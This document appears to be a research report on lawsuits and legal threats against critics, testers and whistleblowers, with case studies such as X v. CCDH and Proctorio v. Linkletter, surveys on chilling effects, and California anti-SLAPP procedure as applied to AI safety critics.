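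Publicity can also distort the record in the other direction, by exaggerating the pressure on critics. Advocacy groups gain attention and sympathy from stories about pressure from a powerful company, and they choose which details to tell first. An employer that has dismissed someone may be unable to explain why without exposing a complainant or risking a lawsuit. Some apparent cases of pressure may be ordinary litigation or justified dismissals.

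The main cases all involve OpenAI. This may reflect how it treats critics, but OpenAI also attracted intense press coverage in these years, was sued by a rival and lost many of its safety staff. A fair comparison with Google, Meta, xAI or Anthropic would require knowing how many critics each company has had and how many legal letters it has sent them, and only the companies know the number of letters.

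## Case reports: technology companies' lawsuits against researchers, testers and reporters

Technology companies outside the frontier AI business have sued, or formally threatened to sue, people who tested their products, studied their platforms or published documents about them. AI safety critics do the same kinds of work. Evaluators run tests that the developer may call rigged, independent researchers collect data under the company's terms of service, and reporters or former employees may publish documents that someone wanted to keep secret. The seven disputes below all attracted press coverage, so they are a better guide to how such suits unfold than to how often companies bring them.

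### Tests that the company calls rigged

In August 2022 the Dawn Project, a safety group in California, posted a video of a Tesla running over child-sized mannequins, apparently while controlled by the company's "Full Self-Driving" software. The group publicised the danger in a national television campaign, according to Reuters' *Tesla wants videos of its cars running over child dummies taken down* (2022). Fortune (2022) reported that the video had one million views.

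Tesla replied with a letter headed *Cease and Desist* (2022), in which it called the group's claims defamatory. Its deputy general counsel gave the group's founder, Dan O'Dowd, 24 hours to publish a retraction. She also told him to take down the videos, disclose who had paid for the tests and say whether any Tesla competitors had contributed. Three years later, OpenAI asked its own critics similar questions about funding.

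Tesla had some grounds for complaint. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent testing body, had found that two current Tesla models avoided child dummies. The day before the letter, the news site Electrek had reported that the software was never engaged during the Dawn Project's tests. Carscoops pointed out that O'Dowd also founded a company that makes operating systems for cars, which could make him a competitor.

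But the Dawn Project had kept its raw data. Within about two weeks, it pointed to records indicating that the software was running, and parts of Electrek's report came into question, according to The Washington Post's *Tesla demands removal of video of cars hitting child-size mannequins*. Electrek (2022) still objected that the group had left footage of the active software out of its advert and would not explain why.

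O'Dowd, a billionaire, could afford to defy Tesla's legal threat. The Dawn Project ran a Super Bowl advert against the software in February 2023, and Tesla does not appear to have sued over the video.

In November 2023, Media Matters for America, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors the press, reported that advertisements for major brands were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. Musk promised "a thermonuclear lawsuit", as the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recounts, and X sued within days in a federal court in Texas. X alleged business disparagement (harming a company with false statements about its products or services) and interference with its advertising contracts.

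X alleged that Media Matters had used an account that followed only extremists and large advertisers, and had refreshed the page until ads appeared beside extremist posts. It argued that the resulting screenshots, which it did not call fake, would lead readers to think these pairings were common when almost no ordinary user saw them.

AI evaluators could face the same complaint. Suppose a tester needs 500 attempts to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, then reports only that the chatbot explained it. The report is accurate, but the developer could argue that it implies the chatbot does this readily. That would be much harder to argue if the tester also reported the number of attempts.

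Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss X's case in August 2024, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Texas judge who owns Tesla stock rules Elon Musk can take media watchdog...*. A judge at that stage assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not mean O'Connor believed them. Techdirt's *Elon Musk's Ridiculous SLAPP Suit Gets Green Light from Partisan Judge* (2024) argued that Musk had in effect already won, because the suit could continue.

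That was an exaggeration, but the suit has been a heavy burden. A federal appeals court found in July 2025 that the Texas court had not properly considered moving the case to California, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters' Texas to California Bid* (2025). But the case was still in Texas the following April, and a judge then ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*), a disclosure that winning the case later would not undo.

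X also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025) reports that the Irish suit concerns an allegedly defamatory article. A federal judge in California blocked the foreign litigation, but in December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the block because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it. By then the group said it had spent millions of dollars on its defence, according to *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). In 2024 it laid off about a dozen staff, which its president blamed partly on the legal campaign against it.

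### Suits over how the critic gathered evidence

Four months before suing Media Matters, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate speech and misinformation. CCDH had reported in February 2023 that ten accounts Musk had reinstated could earn the platform up to $19 million a year in advertising. CCDH gathered the accounts' posts with a scraping tool, a program that automatically collects data from web pages. X's terms of service forbade scraping without permission, and CCDH had accepted them when it opened an account in 2019.

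X sued CCDH in a federal court in California for breach of contract. It also alleged that CCDH had borrowed another organisation's login to see X data held by Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media. X argued that this was computer misuse and interference with its contract with Brandwatch. It claimed at least tens of millions of dollars in damages, saying that advertisers had stopped or postponed spending after reading CCDH's work.

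Judge Charles Breyer dismissed all of X's claims against CCDH in March 2024. He wrote at the start of his ruling, *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), that the case "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X's lawyers had told him at the hearing that the case was about data security. When he asked why they had not sued for defamation, they answered, "we simply did not bring it."

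Breyer cited the Texas suit against Media Matters as further evidence that X meant to punish its critics. O'Connor, ruling five months later, deferred that question, according to Law & Crime.

The Ninth Circuit heard X's appeal on 30 September 2026 but has yet to decide it, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that one judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. CCDH has continued to criticise Musk's companies, and in January 2026 it published research on sexualised images made with Grok, his AI company's chatbot. But it has now been defending itself for more than three years, despite winning in the first court to hear the case.

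Proctorio's suit against Ian Linkletter also concerned how a critic obtained his evidence, and here the company had a stronger case. Linkletter worked in the education faculty of the University of British Columbia in 2020, when the pandemic moved exams online. Proctorio sells software that monitors students through their webcams during exams. Linkletter thought the software was harmful and tweeted links to Proctorio's instructional videos on YouTube to support his criticism. The videos described functions with names such as "Abnormal Head Movement" and "Record Room", according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

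Proctorio sued Linkletter in September 2020 for copyright infringement and breach of confidence. He asked the courts to dismiss the case under British Columbia's anti-SLAPP law, but they let it continue. To win a claim for breach of confidence, a company has to show that the information was confidential, that the defendant received it in circumstances that created a duty to keep it confidential, and that the defendant used it without permission to the company's detriment.

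Linkletter argued that almost everything in the videos was already public, but the videos were unlisted, so viewers needed a link to find them. The judge found that Linkletter could get the links only by signing in as a course instructor and accepting Proctorio's terms of service, according to Canadian Lawyer's *BC Court of Appeal upholds copyright infringement claim of exam monitoring software Proctorio*. Proctorio therefore had a genuine claim that he had used material he had agreed not to share, whatever its motive for suing. Linkletter's argument that disclosure served the public interest did not persuade the courts to end the case. He could probably have made much of his criticism without the links, by describing functions Proctorio had already made public, but readers would have had less reason to believe him.

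The parties settled in late 2025, after five years. The terms are confidential, but both sides said no money changed hands, as Friesen (2025) reported in *Former UBC employee and exam monitoring software company settle lawsuit*. An injunction required Linkletter to remove two tweets, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Proctorio Settles Curious Lawsuit With Librarian Who Shared Public YouTube Videos*.

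Linkletter said he had put his life savings "ten times over" into the defence. About 900 donors and his staff union contributed tens of thousands of dollars more. He kept speaking against exam surveillance during the suit. In the slides for an October 2025 talk, BCcampus' *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens* (2025), he noted that UBC had largely banned Proctorio in March 2021. The suit therefore continued for more than four years after his university had mostly stopped using the product.

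### Suits over documents

In September 2023, Jack Poulson, a journalist who reports on the surveillance industry, published a police report about the arrest of Premise Data's chief executive. He had previously written about the company's intelligence work for American special forces. The authorities had brought no charges, and a court had sealed the arrest record the year before, according to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog.

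The executive left the company that December. In October 2024 he sued Poulson for $25 million, arguing that the story had cost him his job. He made more than a dozen claims, including defamation, and relied heavily on a California law against publishing sealed arrest reports, according to Gazetteer SF. He also sued Substack, which hosted Poulson's newsletter, and Amazon Web Services, which hosted Substack. Neither company had any particular reason to risk $25 million for one journalist, so suing them gave the executive another way to get the story removed.

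The executive had a real interest in privacy, since courts seal arrest records to keep an accusation that never led to charges from following someone for life. But Poulson argued that the First Amendment protected his reporting, and in February 2025 the trial judge struck the complaint under California's anti-SLAPP law. A state appeals court upheld that decision in September 2026, as Noble (2026) reported in *Victory! California Appeals Court Refuses to Revive Surveillance Tech CEO's Meritless Lawsuit*. Noble works for EFF, which represented Poulson.

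This is close to the best result a sued journalist can hope for, and it still took almost two years. The first ruling took only four months, but EFF's *Blackman v. Substack, et al* lists more than 60 court papers from that period, including an application for an emergency order and disputes about whether the executive could sue under a false name. A lawyer has to read every paper and answer many of them, so even early dismissal is expensive.

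Jessica Kivell, a healthcare worker in Arkansas, ended up in court over documents, like Poulson. She asked the state's utility regulator for records to find out who would pay for a data centre project in West Memphis. The records it released indicated that Google would pay only a third of the cost of a new solar plant to power the data centre, although Google had promised that other electricity customers would not have to pay. Kivell gave the records to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, which reported on them in August 2026.

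Entergy Arkansas, the utility that was to build the solar plant, then sued her in federal court; Google did not sue. Entergy also sued the newspaper, its reporter and a second paper that said it had never had the records. Entergy claimed the regulator had released trade secrets by mistake, and asked the court to stop the defendants from discussing them and to make the Democrat-Gazette take down its story. It also said the newspaper had got its sums wrong, but it could have corrected a miscalculation without going to court. Stern (2026), in *An Arkansas Mom Obtained Public Records About a New Data Center*, describes the suit as hopeless because the Supreme Court has long protected the press when it publishes information that the government released in error. A judge refused to gag the newspaper, and two weeks later Entergy dropped its case against the paper.

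Stern is a press freedom advocate and has no sympathy for Entergy. But even if the papers did contain trade secrets, it is hard to see what Kivell did wrong, because she asked a public body for records and it gave them to her.

Some critics give in to legal threats. In 2023, the news agency Reuters published an investigation of Appin, an Indian company that it accused of hacking politicians, executives and military officials for paying clients. A court in India ordered Reuters to take the article down. Publishers elsewhere then received demands to remove their own coverage, although the order did not bind them. *Slapp stories*, a running series on the blog Techdirt by Masnick, Dark Helmet and colleagues, describes two responses. Techdirt refused, with EFF's help, and heard nothing more. Lawfare, a respected website on law and national security, removed the disputed passages from its article.

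Reuters later persuaded the Indian court to reverse its order and put its investigation back online. Two years after that, Lawfare's article was still missing the passages. A threat can therefore keep true information out of circulation after the threat's legal basis is gone, because a publisher that gave in has little to gain by returning to the subject.

### What companies gain by avoiding a defamation claim

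X sued CCDH and Proctorio sued Linkletter without pleading defamation, and Entergy's case against Kivell was about secrecy. In each case, the company was also unhappy about what the critic had published. The choice of claim affects what the company has to prove, including whether the critic can win by showing that the criticism was true.

| Claim | What the company must broadly show | Is truth an answer? | Example |
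|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false and harmful statement, and fault | Yes | Tesla's letter to the Dawn Project |
| Business disparagement | A false statement that caused financial loss, made with malice | Yes | X's Texas suit against Media Matters |
| Breach of contract | A promise, a breach and a resulting loss | No | X against CCDH, over scraping |
| Breach of confidence or trade secrets | Secret information, and its wrongful use or disclosure | No | Proctorio against Linkletter; Entergy against Kivell |
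| Copyright | Unauthorised copying or sharing of a protected work | No | Proctorio against Linkletter |
| Computer misuse | Access without authority, and technical harm | No | X against CCDH, over Brandwatch |
| Interference with contract | A deliberate disruption of the company's contract with someone else | Not necessarily | X against CCDH and Media Matters |

Truth can count against the speaker in a lawsuit for breach of confidence, because the company alleges that the information was real and that the speaker had no right to share it. A former employee who publishes an internal test report to support a warning gives the developer most of the evidence for such a claim.

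Companies may plead these claims because they fit the facts. A developer has a legitimate interest in stopping outsiders from using borrowed passwords, and a software company is entitled to protect its unpublished materials. The clearest sign that a company is really suing over criticism is the loss it claims. X admitted in court that it had claimed no losses that it would have suffered if CCDH had scraped the posts but published nothing. Apart from legal fees and the cost of investigating the Brandwatch access, X sought compensation only for advertisers' reaction to CCDH's reports.

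American courts have limited plaintiffs' ability to avoid the requirements of defamation law by bringing a different kind of claim over a publication. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a public figure who sues over a publication for emotional distress must still prove actual malice. In 1999, a federal appeals court applied the same principle to Food Lion, a supermarket chain whose food handling ABC had investigated undercover. Food Lion could not recover the sales it lost after the broadcast without meeting the standards of a defamation claim. Judge Charles Breyer relied on both cases when he rejected X's claim for lost advertising.

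Breyer also held that X's contract claim failed on ordinary contract principles. A company can recover only losses that the other side could have foreseen when the parties made the agreement. When CCDH accepted the terms of service in 2019, it could not have known that Musk would buy the platform and restore banned accounts, or that advertisers would leave after reading CCDH's research on the results. He added that a company generally cannot recover for reputational damage in a contract claim.

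But Breyer left open whether CCDH had broken its contract by scraping, and whether a ban on scraping is enforceable against research in the public interest. The Knight Institute and its allies had argued that courts should refuse to enforce such a ban when a company uses it to avoid the standards for defamation. Breyer also remarked that the law does not stop big companies from suing small nonprofits if the companies' claims are otherwise sound.

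A company can recover losses that do not depend on publication. After anti-abortion activists secretly recorded staff at Planned Parenthood, which runs abortion clinics, the Ninth Circuit let the organisation recover the cost of extra security, which it could have incurred even if nobody had published the recordings. An AI developer could likewise claim the cost of repairing a system that a tester had damaged. Such a claim would usually be worth far less than tens of millions of dollars, but a court might not dismiss it before the tester had paid for an expensive defence.

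The rule that protected CCDH may not help former employees who have signed non-disparagement agreements. Breyer distinguished *Cohen v. Cowles Media* because the newspapers in that case broke their promise by publishing their source's name, and someone who breaks a non-disparagement agreement also does so by speaking.

A company's choice of claim can also deprive the defendant of an anti-SLAPP law's protection. California's law covers contract claims that are really about speech, so Breyer could strike out X's contract and interference claims under it. But the law does not cover claims under federal statutes, so he had to dismiss the computer misuse claim under the ordinary rules, on the ground that X had not suffered technical harm. Copyright claims in the United States are also federal, and trade-secret claims can be. English law also gives companies a reason to choose claims other than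 defamation, because they have to prove serious financial loss to sue for defamation but not for breach of confidence.

Terms of service are likely to matter more for AI than they did for social media, because testing a chatbot's safeguards means trying to get past them, which many developers' terms restrict. Unlike a former employee's severance agreement, these terms apply to anyone who opens an account. At least one AI developer, Elon Musk's xAI, has already sued a user over its terms, though not for publishing research. It accused a woman of breaching them by suing it in New York, and argued that the dispute belonged in Texas, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, where federal courts must follow the Ninth Circuit. Its decision in the CCDH case will therefore affect how much either company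 could claim from a researcher who broke its terms and then published the results.

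## Surveys and interviews: do legal threats change what people say?

Ian Linkletter kept criticising exam surveillance after he was sued, but Lawfare removed passages from an article because of a legal demand. Individual cases cannot show which response is more common, so researchers and press-freedom groups have asked larger groups of people about legal threats. Their figures measure how often people receive threats better than they measure what those people then leave unsaid.

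### Journalists

The Foreign Policy Centre's *Unsafe for Scrutiny* reports a September and October 2020 survey of 63 investigative journalists in 41 countries who covered financial crime and corruption. Of these, 73% had been threatened with legal action over something they had published, according to The Shift News' *Journalists are receiving legal threats at an alarming rate* (2020). Outside the journalists' own countries, the United Kingdom was by far the most common source of legal threats, which fits the expense and the burden of proof in English libel cases.

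Reporters in general probably receive threats less often than this. The centre was interested in journalists who had been targeted for their work, and three networks of investigative reporters supported the survey. One of them, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), shared the questionnaire with its members, who made up much of the sample, according to ICIJ's *Threats, violence, trolling and frivolous lawsuits used to silence journalists* (2020). ICIJ had more than 260 members, so fewer than a quarter of them replied even if every respondent was a member, and those with a threat to report had the most reason to take part.

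A larger and broader survey, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Weaponising the Law*, produced a lower figure. It draws on 493 journalists from the foundation's alumni network. Nearly half said that they or their media organisation faced legal threats, according to WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers. Even that figure includes journalists who had received no threat themselves but worked for an outlet that had. The threats also involved laws other than defamation, including cybercrime and espionage laws.

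Neither figure shows whether a threat changed what anyone published. Interviews come closer to showing this. For *Self-censorship on the rise*, University of Sheffield researchers interviewed 31 journalists and editors, four media lawyers and 14 other experts in 2023. Nineteen of the journalists and all four lawyers brought up defamation without prompting. One editor-in-chief described a well-known trick against local papers, in which a lawyer sends a stern letter knowing that the paper can't afford to fight, and the paper apologises and retracts whether or not the claim would have succeeded. A media lawyer said a publisher's own costs in a fairly simple UK libel case could reach £1 million.

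The clearest example of a story lost to a legal threat involved a claim other than defamation. Schools Week, an education newspaper, planned to report consultants' daily rates, which a government website had briefly published by mistake. The consulting firm threatened to seek an injunction. Fighting it would probably have cost more than £100,000 whatever the outcome, and the story never ran. Several editors told the Sheffield researchers that legal threats had shifted from libel towards privacy, confidentiality and data protection. X and Proctorio similarly relied on claims other than defamation against their critics.

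Fear of a suit also made some reporting more careful. One investigative journalist described footnoting every fact in a story, including a weather forecast to support a line about rain, and having an uninvolved colleague check it all. A company facing a serious accusation has good reason to want that care. Defamation law is meant to make editors cut doubtful claims that lack evidence, but a survey that only asks people whether they hold back will count this as self-censorship, along with dropping a true story for lack of money.

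Media Defence's *Journalist Impact Survey* (2026) found that all but one of its 23 respondents (95%) had continued reporting after their legal case, some of them from exile, although some had changed how they worked. The respondents, from 14 countries, were journalists whom Media Defence had helped to defend in cases that closed in 2025, so they had support with their legal costs. The survey would probably have missed reporters who deleted a story as soon as they received a legal letter, because they would not have had a case for Media Defence to take on.

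The result is consistent with legal help keeping people talking, but cannot establish that it does without a comparison group of journalists who had no such help. Journalists who continue working also do not necessarily feel safe. In Media Defence's *Our Journalist Impact Survey 2024*, 80% of 24 respondents expected to face legal action in future.

### Scientists and security researchers

People under pressure may keep speaking but more carefully, so looking only for outright silence could miss the effect. In *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Joanna Kempner studied American scientists whose federal grants, many of them for research on sex and HIV, had come under attack in Congress. Kempner interviewed 30 of them and surveyed 82. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications. These scientists faced political pressure rather than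 lawsuits, but much like some of Media Defence's journalists, they kept working and became more guarded.

Security researchers look for flaws in other people's software, so their work closely resembles that of outside evaluators of AI models. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed security researchers and journalists about threats arising from their work. Half of the respondents had received at least one legal threat, and researchers were as likely to have received one as journalists. More than 100 people responded, according to Whittaker's site, This Week in Security. Whittaker had invited them through an open call on social media that asked readers to share it. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the call. The call also said that the survey was about threats, so people who had received them may have been more likely to respond.

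That makes the 50% useless as an estimate for the whole field, and Doe and Whittaker partly acknowledge this by calling the survey a pilot. The survey is more useful as a check on public records. About 50 people who had received legal threats responded to a single call for volunteers, while *Research Threats*, a public archive of threats against security researchers, listed only 75 confirmed incidents in July 2026. Some of the 50 were journalists, whom the archive does not cover, but the comparison suggests that many threats never become public.

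This Week in Security recounts that one survey respondent's news outlet retracted a story to avoid having to reveal a source's identity in court. The retraction was unrelated to whether the story was true.

Lawfare has published interviews with security researchers and people who study social media platforms. Legal risk weighed on them even when nobody carried out the threat. Those who study platforms faced increasingly political threats from powerful people who disliked their findings. Some legal risks had fallen, but the researchers were unsure this would last, because many of the improvements rest on informal decisions and non-binding guidance. Some security researchers who are afraid to report a flaw keep it to themselves, so the people who depend on the software never learn of it.

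### What people expect they would do

In *Internet Surveillance, Regulation, and Chilling Effects Online* (2017), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney asked more than 1,200 American internet users how they would react to several hypothetical situations, including a law against cyberbullying, government surveillance and a legal notice addressed to them personally. The personal notice and government surveillance consistently had the largest effects on what people said they would do online. Younger people and women were more likely to say they would hold back. Some respondents also said they would become more cautious if someone they knew received such a notice.

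Respondents only imagined receiving a legal notice, and people are poor at predicting their own behaviour, so the size of these effects means little. The ranking of the scenarios is more reliable, because someone who exaggerates their caution probably does so in every scenario. It is also consistent with the effect of a threatening letter in the earlier model. However, Penney based the notice on American copyright procedure, and someone who receives a takedown notice for a video may react differently from someone accused of lying about a company's safety tests.

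The effect on acquaintances matters in a small field like AI safety, where colleagues who hear that a researcher has received a legal threat may quietly drop their own criticisms. A survey limited to people who have received threats would miss them.

### Staff at AI companies

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Their reasons included fear of being blacklisted by the industry (42%) and fear of losing equity (40%).

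The figure has little bearing on defamation. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the figure would include someone who kept quiet about an inflated sales claim. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of frontier developers. And these people stayed silent in meetings, where qualified privilege makes a libel suit unlikely. If people hold back even there, they have strong reasons for silence that no reform of defamation law would remove.

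The University of Manchester interviewed engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers could readily identify ethical problems in the systems they built, but many lacked the authority, incentives and organisational support to act on them, according to the university's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026).

Questionnaires can also underestimate how much people hold back. Levin (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, studied a consulting firm whose staff filled in a short survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, an employee gave a good score in the survey and then raised a substantive concern in the interview. Even in the interview, they tended to soften what they said.

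Some AI staff do not know how to raise a concern. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, interviewed current and former employees of frontier developers. Its *Call on AI Companies* reports that many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another thought that using official channels was more likely to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" than dismissal. AIWI was campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, so it had an interest in finding confusion, but five of the six companies it examined in 2025 had not published one. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, though the letter may not have alleged defamation.

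A few insiders have spoken about lawsuits. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, signed the 2024 letter calling for a right to warn. He gave the company credit for dropping its non-disparagement terms but wrote that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Hilton did not say what the suit would be for, and a claim over leaked secrets seems at least as likely as one for libel.

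*Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI* includes a different account from another person who had signed OpenAI's exit agreement. This person could not recall the financial penalties ever affecting a decision, and cared more about keeping a reputation for honouring promises, so that AI companies would continue to trust them with confidential information. The same person said that many researchers and lab employees felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies beyond a small circle. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that the financial penalties may not explain the silence. Many people in AI safety depend on good relations with the companies they might criticise.

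Insiders may also be responding by hiding their names. AIWI selected 30 anonymous disclosures about AI from March 2025 to February 2026, 16 of them about safety. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* notes that these 30 outnumbered all the named cases AIWI had documented over nearly a decade. AIWI attributes the anonymity to fear of retaliation, which is plausible. But the industry and the number of reporters covering it also grew quickly, and both would produce more anonymous sources even if nobody had become more afraid.

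A brief search found no study that measures fear of defamation suits specifically among AI safety critics. AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey that asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about barriers to speaking up, and AIWI plans to publish a report. To show whether defamation threats deter people, such a survey would have to ask about public criticism separately from internal reports, and about fear of a libel suit separately from fear of dismissal, a contract claim, or the loss of access or equity. It would also miss outside critics, whom the companies cannot dismiss and who may fear a lawsuit most.

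### Thirty whistleblower cases

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined what happened to people who did speak. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. They spent an hour and a half to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic sources.

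At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers (57%) suffered retaliation. The sources were unclear in three more cases, so the share could be as high as 67%. Beri and Baker also looked for reasons that might have discouraged each person from reporting.

| Possible deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social disapproval | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 12 | 5 | 13 |
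| Fear of legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Harm to the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 |

Fear of retaliation was a factor in at least 43% of cases, and fear of legal consequences in at least 17%. The unclear cases could change these figures considerably. Where the sources gave a clear answer, 13 of 18 people feared retaliation and five of 17 feared legal consequences. The difference remains, but the numbers are very small.

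"Legal consequences" also covers much more than defamation. A fifth of the cases came from intelligence work, where the main legal danger is prison. In discussing retaliation, Beri and Baker give rates for harassment (27–37%), unjust dismissal (20–30%) and death threats (13–23%), but none for lawsuits or defamation claims.

At least one person in the sample, David Lochridge, was sued. He was director of marine operations at OceanGate, which built submersibles for deep-sea tourism, and warned that its new vessel was unsafe. OceanGate dismissed him and in 2018 sued him for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets, among other claims. These claims, too, would not have required the company to prove him wrong. The two sides settled. In 2023 OceanGate's submersible *Titan* imploded on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard.

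Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people whose reports became known and had some effect. Everyone in it who was afraid spoke anyway, so the study, like the publicly known AI cases, leaves out people whom fear kept silent. Famous cases may also involve more retaliation than ordinary ones, partly because retaliation makes a case newsworthy.

### Independent AI testers

The evidence about independent testers of AI models is mostly testimony. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and more than 20 co-authors argued that developers' terms of service discourage good-faith safety research. They wrote that some researchers feared the company would suspend their accounts or take legal action if they tested a model or published the results. Hundreds of people signed an accompanying open letter that asked companies to protect such research.

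The co-authors were describing their own field, so they were well placed to know about the fear, but they also wanted companies to change their policies. People could sign the letter because they agreed with the proposal, even if they had never held anything back themselves. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, called for standard ways of reporting flaws in AI models and again for legal protection for those who find them. Neither paper measured how many testers had abandoned a test or withheld a result.

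Both papers mainly covered legal claims over how testers use a model, with little on defamation. Account suspensions are better documented than lawsuits. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was showing that its model could reproduce frames from well-known films. The company didn't need a lawyer or a court to do this. Southen published his findings with the scientist Gary Marcus in January 2024, but a tester whose income depends on access to a model might have stopped after the first ban.

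## Anti-SLAPP statutes in the United States

When a company sues a speaker, an anti-SLAPP law lets the speaker ask a judge to dismiss a weak claim before the expensive part of the case begins, and usually to make the company pay the speaker's legal fees. It does not help a tester whose account a company has closed unless the company also sues. Congress has never passed a general anti-SLAPP law, according to *Latest Developments*, a guide for journalists from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A speaker's protection therefore depends on which state's law applies and whether the company sues in state or federal court.

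### A California motion, step by step

California's statute, section 425.16 of the Code of Civil Procedure, dates from 1992. It matters for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in the state. Suppose one of them sues a former employee in a California state court over a blog post saying that the company released a model before finishing the safety tests it had promised. She has 60 days after receiving the complaint to file a special motion to strike it. Filing the motion freezes discovery, so the company cannot demand her messages or question her under oath unless the judge finds good cause for a specific request.

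Under California's anti-SLAPP statute, a defendant must first show that the company's claim arises from her speech or petitioning on a public issue. The statute protects statements in official proceedings, statements about matters that an official body is considering, statements in a public forum on an issue of public interest, and other conduct that furthers free speech on such an issue. A blog post about the testing of a widely used AI model easily qualifies. She doesn't have to prove that the company wants to silence her. The California Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2002, so the statute can apply even if the company sincerely believes that she lied about it.

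An anti-SLAPP motion can fail if the speech serves a private grudge, even if the speech is public. In San Diego, the owner of a marketing agency allegedly paid employees to post more than 100 negative reviews of a pizza shop after the city limited parking outside it. When the shop claimed defamation, he filed an anti-SLAPP motion. According to *Brief in Opposition* (Praskievicz, 2026), a filing on the shop's behalf, the judge denied the motion because the reviews served a personal dispute and contributed nothing to public debate. A former employee whose post mostly attacks a disliked manager could lose a motion for the same reason.

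If she gets past the first step, the company must show a "probability" that it will win. Despite that word, the company needs only enough evidence on every element of its claim to support a verdict if a jury believed it. The judge does not estimate the odds or weigh one side's evidence against the other's. A sworn statement from the company's head of testing that the tests were complete would probably be enough evidence of falsity. If the company is a public figure, it would also need evidence that she knew her account was false or seriously doubted it.

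The actual-malice rule did little to shorten Alan Dershowitz's suit against CNN. Under California's section 425.16, however, the rule can end a case within months, because a company suing a speaker has to produce evidence of her state of mind before it has seen her messages. Even a company with a sound case that it was the victim of a deliberate lie may be unable to prove it at that stage unless the judge allows some discovery.

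If the company fails, the judge strikes the claim and orders the company to pay her legal fees for the motion. She risks much less by filing the motion, since the company recovers its fees only if the motion was frivolous or meant solely to cause delay. If the judge denies the motion, she can appeal immediately, and proceedings on that claim stop until the higher court decides. The company can also appeal if it loses. Jack Poulson won his first ruling within four months, but the company executive's appeal kept the case going for another year and a half.

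The motion can also be used against claims very different from libel. Vick and Prather (2025), in *ANTI-SLAPP Workshop*, describe a professor who sued to stop the University of California from releasing records to a research-integrity group. A state appeals court held in 2023 that the group could use the motion because asking for public records was part of its reporting. Jessica Kivell was in a similar position when Entergy sued her over public records in Arkansas, although her case was in federal court.

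### When the speaker is a business

Businesses soon used the motion against customers and competitors who sued them over their advertising, so California added section 425.17 in 2003. It bars a speaker whose main business is selling goods or services from using the motion if the lawsuit concerns a factual statement about that speaker's own business or a competitor's. The speaker must have made the statement to win sales or while delivering a product or service, and the audience must generally be customers or people likely to influence them. A speaker whose motion is denied on this ground has no right to an immediate appeal.

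An AI developer that tells customers a rival's model failed its safety tests could easily fall within this exemption. A commercial evaluator usually would not, because the developers it criticises are its subjects or clients rather than its competitors. In *Simpson Strong-Tie v. Gore* (2010), a manufacturer sued a lawyer over an advertisement for clients that suggested the manufacturer's screws might be defective. The California Supreme Court let the lawyer use the motion because neither he nor his competitors sold screws. An evaluator would be in a weaker position if it also sold a safety filter and criticised a developer that sold one too.

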